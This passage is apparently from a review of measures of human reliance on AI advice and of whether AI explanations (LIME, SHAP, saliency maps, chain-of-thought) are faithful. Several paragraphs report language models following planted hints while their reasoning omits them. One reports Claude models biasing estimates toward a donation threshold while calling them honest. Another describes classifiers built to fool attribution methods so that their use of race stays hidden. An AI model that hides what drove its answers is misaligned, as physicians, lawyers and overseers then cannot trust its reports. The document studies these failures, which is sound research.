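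Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four rows because in those rows the person's first answer matched the AI's. Suppose a physician judges a lesion benign, the software then labels it low-risk, and the physician keeps the original judgment. The physician would have done this whether they followed the software or ignored it, so the final answer doesn't show whether they relied on it. If the physician instead switches to "malignant", against both the software and the first answer, something other than reliance on either must have caused the change.

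AI advice can do harm even when it agrees with a person's initial judgement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A physician who was unsure about a benign reading might have asked a colleague, but a matching label from the AI could remove the doubt. The experiment would record the same answer before and after the advice. A confidence rating might reveal the effect, but RAIR and RSR, the measures that Schemmer and colleagues propose, do not use one.

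### RAIR and RSR

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) summarise the four informative outcomes. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

- RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- RSR = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong.

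Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. Only a person who tells good advice from bad in every such case scores 1 on both.

Researchers need both numbers because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those whose explanations only listed features, but a lower RSR than those with no explanation. If only RAIR had been reported, the examples would have looked like a success. The estimates were imprecise, with plausible differences ranging from about 1% or less up to 33% for RAIR and 25% for RSR.

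When a task has more than two possible answers, both measures also leave out some disagreements between the person and the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay participants to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. If a patient had dengue, but the participant first said influenza and the AI said cold, the case would count towards neither measure, even if the participant then switched to cold.

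Another limitation of RAIR and RSR is that they require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that many real decisions do not begin with an independent human judgment, and that people in experiments may anchor on their own first guess. They re-examined an experiment in which participants classified everyday images. Those who answered before seeing the advice followed the AI less often than those who saw it at once, and they also got fewer images right. A RAIR or RSR from an answer-first experiment may therefore be a poor guide to reliance in a clinic where the AI's label appears with the image.

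### Reliance compared with a rational decision-maker

Guo and colleagues start from an apparent contradiction in many experiments, where people seem to have relied on an AI both too little and too much. People with the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so following it more would have helped. Yet by the usual count, most of the lost accuracy in the same experiments came from people accepting wrong advice.

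Their solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose the cases in which to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

They compare this with the reliance level of an imagined rational decision-maker who sees the case, both answers and any explanation. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are right in cases that look like this one, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their γ is higher than the rational decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower. One wrong recommendation can't show whether a person does either, because γ describes a pattern over many cases.

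Comparing four scores then shows where a person's performance falls short. The first is the person's actual score. The second, the baseline, is the score from the better of two simple policies, always using the person's answer or always using the AI's. The third, the benchmark, is the rational decision-maker's score, and its lead over the baseline is the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers can add. The fourth, which Guo and colleagues call the mis-reliant rational benchmark, is the best score anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

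Reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, is the gap between the benchmark and the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. Discrimination loss is the gap between that best score and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the benchmark's lead over the baseline, which is the possible gain from combining the person and the AI.

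### The same behaviour under two definitions

An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. In 100 yes-or-no cases, a person working alone is right in 70 and the AI is right in 90. They disagree in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 25 of those. They agree in the other 70 cases and are both right in 65 and both wrong in 5.

When the person and the AI agree, the person keeps the shared answer. When they disagree, the person follows the AI in 20 of the 25 cases where it is right and in 4 of the 5 where it is wrong. The final score is 65 + 20 + 1 = 86. RAIR is 20/25, or 0.8, and RSR is 1/5, or 0.2. The person accepts most of the good advice but also four-fifths of the bad advice, which looks like over-reliance.

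Now suppose nothing visible distinguishes the 5 disagreements in which the AI is wrong from the 25 in which it is right. In any disagreement, the AI then has a 25/30, or 83%, chance of being right, so a rational decision-maker would always follow it and score 90. The person followed it in only 24 of the 30 disagreements, a reliance level of 0.8. The best level was 1, so by this definition the person under-relied.

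Suppose instead that a visible feature, such as a blurred image, appears in 6 of the disagreements, including all 5 in which the AI is wrong. The best policy is to follow the AI in the 24 disagreements without the feature, where it is always right, and to keep one's own answer in the other 6. This policy scores 65 + 24 + 5 = 94. Its reliance level is 0.8, the same as the person's, so the person scored lower because of which cases they followed the AI in, not how often they followed it.

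| | Nothing distinguishes the cases | A feature marks 6 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 90 |
| Benchmark | 90 | 94 |
| Best score at a reliance level of 0.8 | 86 | 94 |
| Person's score | 86 | 86 |
| Reliance loss, in cases | 4 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss, in cases | 0 | 8 |

Losses are usually divided by the possible gain from combining the person and the AI. The table gives them in cases instead because that gain is zero in the middle column. In the right-hand column, the possible gain is 4 cases, so the discrimination loss of 8 cases would be 8/4, or twice the possible gain.

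The right remedy depends on whether a visible feature distinguishes the cases the AI gets wrong. If none does, telling the person how accurate the AI is could recover the 4 lost cases. If the feature is visible, the person needs to learn that the AI fails on blurred images, and general encouragement or warnings would help little.

The result can also change when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that in all 30 disagreements the person thinks a lesion is malignant and the AI thinks it is benign, and that nothing else distinguishes the cases. Always following the AI would miss 5 cancers, while never following it would cause 25 needless biopsies. If a missed cancer is more than five times as bad as a needless biopsy, the person should never follow the AI in these cases. The person who followed it 24 times therefore relied on it far too much, although they relied on it too little when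 all errors were equally bad.

### What the rational benchmark adds, and its weak point

Guo and colleagues applied their method to published experiments. In one, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was best, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it.

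Another experiment asked participants to predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first brought people closer to the right level of reliance but did not help them recognise when the AI was wrong.

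The benchmark is the weak point because researchers have to estimate what a rational decision-maker could have known. When every case is different, as with medical images or legal texts, a researcher who looks back over 30 disagreements can always find some detail that separates the 5 AI errors from the rest. In the invented example, a benchmark built that way would score 95, the most anyone could get by choosing between the two answers. Researchers using it would attribute 8 of the person's 9 lost cases to poor discrimination, even if nothing visible had distinguished the errors from the other disagreements.

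Guo and colleagues recognise this problem. They treat the hindsight estimate as an upper bound and calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on held-out data. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. A hospital applying the method to a few dozen disagreements would have far less data for that check.

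The definition also covers only part of the harm because γ, like RAIR and RSR, excludes cases in which the person and the AI agree at first. In the invented example, 5 of the person's 14 final mistakes are in that group, and handling disagreements differently could not prevent them.

### How accuracy can rise through adherence alone

Researchers often test a new display or explanation by asking whether people's decisions became more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show why this can mislead. Suppose a person cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows the AI in a share A of yes-or-no cases. If the AI's accuracy is a, the person's expected accuracy is

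A × a + (1 − A) × (1 − a)

because the person is right after following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following it in half the cases gives an accuracy of 50%, and following it in 90% gives 66%. Every extra 10 points of adherence adds 4 points of accuracy, although the person has learned nothing about when the AI fails. Accuracy reaches its maximum of 70%, the AI's own, when the person follows every recommendation.

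Two interventions can therefore produce the same improvement in opposite ways. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and people who follow it at random in half of them make 50 correct decisions. With one kind of explanation, people follow the AI in only 30 cases, all of which it gets right, so they reject all 30 of its errors but also 40 right answers. With another, they follow it in 90 cases, including all 30 errors, and reject 10 right answers. Both groups make 60 correct decisions, but q falls from 0.5 to 0 in the first and rises to 1 in the second. If the AI's errors are missed cancers, the two explanations would affect patients very differently.

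Real results can come close to this pattern. Schoeffer and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which the AI was right about 67% of the time and participants with one type of explanation followed the AI in 86% of cases. By the formula, people who followed it at random that often would score about 62.5%, and the participants scored 61.5%. When they overrode the AI, they rejected right answers more often than wrong ones.

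Researchers can detect the adherence effect only if they report results for right and wrong advice separately, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does. In that study, adding written explanations raised the measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on adherence did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

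Following the AI more often improves decisions if the AI is more accurate than the person and its errors are no more harmful. But the benefit lasts only while the AI remains accurate. Among patients for whom it is right 40% of the time, the same formula implies that every extra 10 points of adherence lowers accuracy by 2 points.

### How researchers measure reliance in practice

From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten measured reliance from the final answer and the advice, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two classified the technology's dominance over the user as helpful or harmful. Under this classification, switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers would not call it over-reliance.

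Studies that report "over-reliance" may calculate different things. In the invented example, the person's final answer matched 9 of the AI's 10 wrong answers, including 5 where the person had initially agreed with the AI, for an over-reliance rate of 90%. Counting only the wrong advice that contradicted the person's right answer gives 4 out of 5, or 80%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same 4 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 13%. Readers comparing rates across studies need to check the denominator first.

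Schoeffer and colleagues suggest another rule of thumb, by which people over-rely if they follow the AI more often than it is right. The person in the example ended up with the AI's answer in 94 cases, and the AI was right in 90, so they over-relied by this rule too.

The studies have other weaknesses. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, who classified birds, judged hotel reviews or solved mazes, and seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so the literature may be one-sided. Most also measured isolated decisions, whereas a physician may use the same system for years, and how carefully they check it may change over that time.

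### Advice that was reasonable to follow but turned out wrong

Guo and colleagues draw on a distinction by the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether following it was the better choice given what was known at the time. A physician who defensibly followed advice to leave a lesion alone, and later learned that it was malignant, over-relied only by the outcome-graded standard.

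Schemmer and colleagues accept that some errors are undetectable, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems. They write that if an AI's errors are random, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse. They designed RAIR and RSR for tasks in which many errors are systematic, so that a person could learn to recognise them. The remaining dispute is about how often AI errors in a given field are recognisable, which cannot be determined with a measure that grades reliance by its outcome.

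Using such a measure as a target could do harm if people cannot recognise the errors. In the invented example, when nothing distinguishes the cases, the best policy has an RSR of 0. Training hospital staff to raise their RSR would then teach them to reject more advice at random, and every three extra rejections would mean two fewer right answers on average.

Grading by outcome is still useful. Patients suffer from a missed cancer whether or not the physician acted sensibly, so an estimate of expected harm must include every wrong output that someone acted on. Outcomes are also easier to establish than what an ideal decision-maker would have done, and they can reveal unnoticed patterns. For example, the Swedish ECG software's errors on flutter might have seemed random to a physician who saw only one or two a year. It therefore makes sense to measure a system's danger by outcomes and to judge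 its user by the information available at the time.

That information should include what the person could easily have found out. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker can only choose between two answers, and cannot order another test or look up a case. A lawyer who knows that 98% of a system's citations are real would be right to accept each one if there were no way to check. But the lawyer can search a legal database, so filing a citation without checking it is over-reliance even if the citation is real.

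These measures also fit the lawyer's work poorly because the lawyer often has no first answer to compare with the advice. A lawyer who asks for four precedents may have had none in mind. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI outputs often have no single right answer and may need different measures, which researchers have barely begun to develop. For a legal brief, researchers might record which sources the lawyer opened and what the lawyer changed before filing.

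## Whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer

People can pick out an AI's errors only if they can see something that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. An explanation might show them the difference, but one that misdescribes how the system works could hide the error.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third property, because an explanation can be true and clear without helping anyone make a better decision.

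Suppose most of the benign lesions in the biopsy system's training data came from a clinic whose photographs have a dark border, and the system lowers its score whenever that border appears. An overlay highlighting the lesion's smooth edge would be plausible, because smooth edges do suggest a benign lesion, but it would be unfaithful. An overlay highlighting the photograph's border would look absurd, but it would be faithful and more useful, because the physician could see from it that the 2% estimate has little to do with the patient.

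A faithful and plausible explanation can still accompany a wrong answer. A system may really have judged a lesion benign because of its smooth edge, but the lesion may be a cancer that has one. The physician still needs to know whether the answer is right for the patient.

### How LIME and SHAP work

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number that represents its influence on the output. One common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, for example by hiding patches of an image or changing the patient's age, and runs the system on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the weights as the explanation. The weighted sum only approximates the system, and it can be wrong if the system responds to combinations of features or if the altered copies don't resemble real patients.

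SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's score and the average score of a comparison group, called the baseline.

In an invented example, a system's average score is 10%. Given only that the lesion is small, the system gives 6%. Given only that the patient has no family history of skin cancer, it gives 8%. Given both facts, it gives 2%. How much each fact changes the score depends on which is added first, so the Shapley value averages each fact's contribution over the possible orders.

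| Order | Change due to small size | Change due to family history |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 10% to 6%: −4 points | 6% to 2%: −4 points |
| History first | 8% to 2%: −6 points | 10% to 8%: −2 points |
| Average | −5 points | −3 points |

The two averages add up to −8 points, the difference between 10% and 2%. Twenty features can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software usually has to estimate the averages. Most systems also cannot accept "unknown" as an input, so the software substitutes values from other patients, which can create combinations that never occur.

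Even an exact Shapley value is easy to misread as the amount the score would change if that fact were removed. The value for size is −5, but removing that fact would raise the score by 6 points, from 2% to 8%.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

A physician who sees that "diameter" has a value of zero will probably conclude that diameter made no difference to the system. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guesses.

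A feature can have a SHAP value of zero even when it is the only feature the system uses. Suppose a system scores lesions by diameter alone, giving a 2 mm lesion 1% and adding one percentage point for each further millimetre. The baseline consists of one 2 mm lesion and one 8 mm lesion, which score 1% and 7% and average 4%. A 5 mm lesion also scores 4%, so its SHAP value for diameter is zero.

Suppose a second system gives the same scores up to 6 mm but scores the 8 mm lesion at 17%. The baseline average becomes 9%, and the SHAP value for the 5 mm lesion becomes −5. A reader might conclude that a larger diameter would lower the score, when it would raise it. The two systems give the same scores to lesions of around 5 mm, and their attributions differ only because they score the 8 mm lesion in the baseline differently.

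The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A complete method produces attributions that add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline average. A linear method, when the system simply adds up separate effects, gives each feature the value it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for images. Suppose a user relies only on the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with diameter near this case. The theorem states that

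sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the user's guaranteed rates of recognising each possibility correctly. Flipping a coin achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem has three conditions. The system must come from a family flexible enough to include functions made of joined straight segments, which neural networks can represent. The baseline must include cases outside the range the user is asking about. The user must know nothing else about the data or training that would narrow down how the system behaves. The theorem does not apply if the user knows the system is a simple weighted sum. A plain gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes at this point, is still reliable for small enough changes.

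A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on standard datasets and used attributions to predict how the networks would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and gradient methods could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The researchers recommend testing the system more directly, by changing the feature and running the system many times to see how its output changes.

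### Disagreement and deliberate concealment

Two methods can disagree about the same output even when both are calculated correctly. For the second diameter system, LIME would give a positive effect if it used only lesions between 4 and 6 mm, while SHAP gives −5. They differ because LIME describes how the system behaves near this case, while SHAP compares the case with an average. A physician who sees a single bar chart may not know which of these it shows.

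Explanations can also change when a developer retrains a system, even if its accuracy does not. A lesion's diameter and area carry nearly the same information, so one version might rely mainly on diameter and another mainly on area. A ranking of these features would then have to change between versions to stay accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way.

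A developer could also mislead these methods on purpose. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited LIME and SHAP's use of artificial cases to probe a system. They built classifiers that used a sensitive feature such as race when a case looked real, and a harmless feature when it looked artificial. LIME and SHAP could then present the harmless feature as the reason. A court therefore should not treat a vendor's attribution chart as proof that a risk score ignores race. It would learn more from an audit of the scores real defendants received.

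### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. The simplest kind calculates how much making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the score, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. Some other kinds average several maps made from noisy copies of the image, and others add up each pixel's effects as a blank image is gradually changed into the real one.

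The simple map can miss a feature whose effect has already reached its limit. If the dark border has pushed the lesion's score as low as it can go, lightening the border slightly doesn't change the score, so the border stays uncoloured on the map. Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image the system was sensitive to. A bright patch over the lesion doesn't show whether its colour, edge or texture mattered, and the physician may assume whichever reason seems most medically sensible.

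In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic test for saliency maps. They erased what a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, then drew the maps again. A map that depends on what the network learned should change greatly. Plain gradient maps did, but some popular methods produced nearly the same picture because they largely traced the outlines of objects in the image. Those maps would have looked convincing whatever the network had learned. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network and still misrepresent it.

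### Similar cases and counterfactuals

To find similar cases, software turns each case into a list of numbers and looks for the past cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new case. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues use two kinds of example. A factual example is the nearest past case that received the same prediction as the new one, and a counterfactual example is the nearest that received a different prediction.

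Most systems do not use these past cases when they calculate a score, so "the system chose benign because of these three patients" would usually be false. The search may also measure similarity differently from the system. For example, it might match lesions by colour and shape when the system's score depended on the photograph's border. The explanation is faithful if the system scores a new case by comparing it with stored ones.

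A physician can still learn something about the patient from similar cases. Guo and colleagues found that, on a set of chest radiographs, both kinds of example carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP, although much less than the patients' own data.

Another kind of counterfactual is a statement such as "if the lesion were 7 mm wide, the score would be above 5%". Software finds it by searching for a small change to the input that alters the AI system's result. If the software has run the system on the changed case, the statement is true of the system. But dozens of such changes may exist, and the one shown may not mention the lesion's border. The statement also describes how the AI system behaves, not how a disease develops, so it gives no reason to think that the patient's risk would change in the same way.

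### A language model's written reasons

An LLM writes its answer in small pieces, choosing each one based on the text so far. If a physician asks for reasons after it has answered, it generates reasons that fit the answer. Reasoning models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which can then affect the answer. But nothing ensures that the chain of thought mentions everything that influenced the answer.

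Researchers commonly test whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer by planting a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is A". If the answer changes to A, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Researchers showed in 2023 that models could follow such hints while giving unrelated reasons. A 2025 study by Anthropic found that, when a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same transcripts gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

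The problem persists in newer models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project run largely by Redwood Research's automated research software, tested thirty models and found that all of them sometimes followed wrong hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI releases only a summary of the models' reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements.

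A doctor or lawyer may read only the final answer, which can leave out even more than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. The count relied on keywords such as "expert" and "source", which can appear for other reasons, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

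AI explanations of medical answers can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The hint was blunt, and models trained to follow instructions may have treated it as an instruction. But a physician who types "this looks benign to me, do you agree?" is also giving a hint, and the model may respond with medical reasons that make the physician's own opinion look like an independent second opinion.

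Other experiments remove something that the explanation cites. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the passages that individual reasoning steps quoted, the answer changed about 10% of the time.

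These low figures do not prove that the other reasons were false. If a patient has three clear signs of a disease, a good physician would make the same diagnosis from any two of them, although all three were real reasons. This could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed right answers less often than wrong ones, since easy questions tend to contain more clues than necessary. Their finding from repeated trials is harder to dismiss. When the researchers asked a model the same question ten times, it usually gave the same answer, but the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average. Differences in wording may account for some of this, but a physician who reads one list of reasons should not assume that the model would give the same list again.

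Hints can also reach a model through documents it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences on matters such as politics and ethics, either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool. When an answer matched the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to adapt to it if the information came through the tool. A clinical assistant that searches a patient's record could likewise follow an earlier doctor's opinion without saying so in its reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

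Some influences on an answer come from the model's own training. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached that side, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in their reasoning. Qwen models were also biased, but they often stated the aim openly in their reasoning. The task is artificial and many of the biases in the study were small, but the results show that when a model says in its reasoning that it is being impartial, this is weak evidence that its answer is impartial.

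### Citations

A citation can get into an LLM's answer in several ways. The LLM can generate it from patterns in its training data without searching, which is how it can invent a case. It can search first, so that the retrieved documents are part of its input. Or a separate program can look for supporting sources after the answer is finished.

A real and relevant source may therefore have had no effect on the answer. One way to check is to remove the source and run the question again. If the same sentence comes back, the model can produce it without that source, although it may have found the same point in another.

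Faithfulness matters less for citations than for other explanations, because a lawyer can check the source regardless of how the system found it. An unfaithful citation does the most harm when it hides where a claim came from. If an answer repeats a blog post written by one side but cites a neutral judgment that happens to agree with it, the lawyer may not think to look for precedents on the other side.

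### Simpler models, better testing or more explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow in full. One example is a score that adds two points for a lesion wider than 6 mm and one point for an irregular edge. The calculation is the explanation, so the explanation necessarily reflects how the model reached its answer.

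Her argument depends on two main premises. The first is that an explanation that approximates an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, it could replace it. This is true of approximations such as LIME's weighted sum. Error is less of a problem for a counterfactual that the software has checked by running the system, because that explanation is incomplete but not false.

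The second premise is that an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The premise is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, such as blood pressure or previous convictions. It is much weaker for images and free text, and a points score cannot draft a legal brief. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial alternative, in which one component selects part of the input and another makes the prediction from that part alone. The user then knows which part of the input the prediction used, but not why the first component selected it or how the second combined the information in it.

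If an interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one, it will lead to fewer accepted errors only if physicians catch enough more of its errors to make up for the lower accuracy. Faithful explanations alone do not guarantee that they will. If the interpretable model is wrong on 5% of cases and the opaque model on 4%, the share of errors that physicians accept must be less than four-fifths as large for the interpretable model as for the opaque one.

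By contrast, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions, and that doctors and regulators should rely on thorough testing of the system on many patients, including patients from other hospitals. Doctors and regulators already accept drugs without fully understanding how they work if trials show that they are effective. The philosopher Alex London, whose argument Buijsman sets out, adds that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can leave patients undiagnosed.

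The evidence on attribution and written reasons largely supports their first premise. But their remedy is incomplete, because validation measures average performance. It may not protect a patient unlike those in the tests, and if every test hospital's photographs have the same dark border, the system could pass by relying on that border. Validation would also have to test the doctor and the system together. Buijsman cites an experiment with 181 recruiters in which those using an 85% accurate AI chose worse than those using a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

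Explanations can sometimes expose shortcuts such as the border, as their defenders also argue, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that attribution was unreliable for this task. A developer who sees a strange saliency map can crop the border from a thousand photographs and check whether the scores change, so a false lead wastes only some time. A physician with one patient and one map usually cannot run that test, which makes the same map much more dangerous in the clinic.

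The other argument is that people need reasons to contest a decision. Buijsman points out that someone may accept all the facts in a case and still object to the reasoning. Explanations must be faithful to serve this purpose, because a defendant who receives a plausible but false reason for a high risk score may spend a hearing rebutting something that had no effect on the score. Buijsman accepts that current methods often fall short, and proposes giving opaque systems roles in which the human decision-maker can justify the final decision without referring to the AI's output. A physician could do this by pointing to the lesion's appearance and the patient's history. The patient could then question those reasons, but they too might be a plausible account written after the AI's output had already settled the matter.

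Guo and colleagues question whether faithfulness should be the goal. They prove that an explanation calculated only from a case and the system's output cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Real physicians cannot extract everything from an image, so an explanation may still help them notice something they would have missed. Tests of faithfulness cannot establish whether it does, because that depends on the physicians as well as the software.

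## Whether an explanation improves the decision

The common argument for adding explanations to decision support has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation reveals the basis of the AI's advice.
2. The user can judge whether that basis is sound.
3. This judgement separates right advice from wrong, because wrong advice tends to have an unsound basis.
4. Explanations therefore reduce over-reliance.

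If the argument is right, a physician who sees that a 2% score depends on the photograph's dark border will disregard the score. Explanations sometimes work this way. But each premise can be false, and an explanation can sometimes help even when the first premise is false.

### Testing the premises

Feature attributions and written reasons often fail to reveal the basis of an answer, as the previous section described. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this hardly matters for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct a justification afterwards. A justification that lets someone else check the answer is useful even if it misdescribes how the answer was found.

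Judging the basis of advice takes knowledge and effort. A list of all the weights in a large linear model would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, but nobody could use it to check a single prediction. Fok and Weld write that people may also take reasons that match their intuitions as confirmation and explain away reasons that don't.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an explanation separately from the effect of the advice, and found that explanations made the students it tested more confident but no more accurate. The 27 master's students had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw either a heatmap or written reasons and could revise it again. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, and was 48.8%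 after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed after the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. The sample was small, and students who had just reconsidered an answer may have been reluctant to change it again.

Even a user who judges the reasons well may not learn whether the advice is right. Fok and Weld describe a program that labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The praise is a credible reason for the label, but the label is wrong. Advice can also be right for a bad reason, and a careful user may then reject it or, at best, have to solve the problem from scratch.

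*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, describes an experiment in which medical students did not distinguish the AI's right advice from its wrong advice. Explanations raised the students' diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong.

### Why an explanation cannot help an ideal reasoner

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues ask what an explanation could add for an ideal reasoner. This reasoner knows how often the disease occurs with every combination of patient data, AI prediction and explanation, and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Let X be the data about the case, Ŷ the prediction, Z the explanation, and R the best expected utility that the reasoner can achieve with given information. If the software calculates Z from X and Ŷ alone, then

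R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

so the explanation adds nothing.

The proof uses an ordering of information that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as good as another if someone who has the first could produce the second from it without knowing the true state of the world. The person with the first source can then imitate anyone who has only the second, so they can do at least as well in any decision, whatever the losses.

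Someone with the data and the prediction can produce the explanation by running the explanation software, and someone who also has the explanation can ignore it. Each set of information is therefore at least as good as the other, so they are equally good.

If two of 100 lesions with identical photographs and scores were malignant, the software would draw the same overlay on all 100, so the overlay could not help anyone identify the two malignant ones.

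By the same reasoning, if the reasoner has everything the AI used, the prediction adds nothing either, because R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). But AI predictions clearly help real people, so the result does not prove that explanations are useless. It means that any benefit must come from differences between real users or explanations and those in the proof.

One difference is that people cannot process all of their inputs. Guo and colleagues consider a user who perceives the case imperfectly, as a tired physician might miss a small dark patch on a photograph. An overlay could make that patch easier to notice. They also consider a user with accurate beliefs who doesn't always choose the best action. An explanation could help this user estimate whether the prediction is right and decide how much to rely on it. However, someone who knows nothing about how the data or the predictions relate to the disease cannot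 assess an explanation. To help that user, an explanation would have to contain direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

Real users also know much less about the system than the ideal reasoner does. A physician may see the dark border without knowing that the system's scores depend on it.

The result also does not cover explanations that bring in outside documents. Suppose a system retrieves an old biopsy report the physician had not seen, or a judgment the lawyer had not read. The reader cannot deduce the document's contents from the case and the AI's answer, so the document could help even an ideal reasoner. This exception is important for LLMs that search for sources.

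### Three values of an explanation

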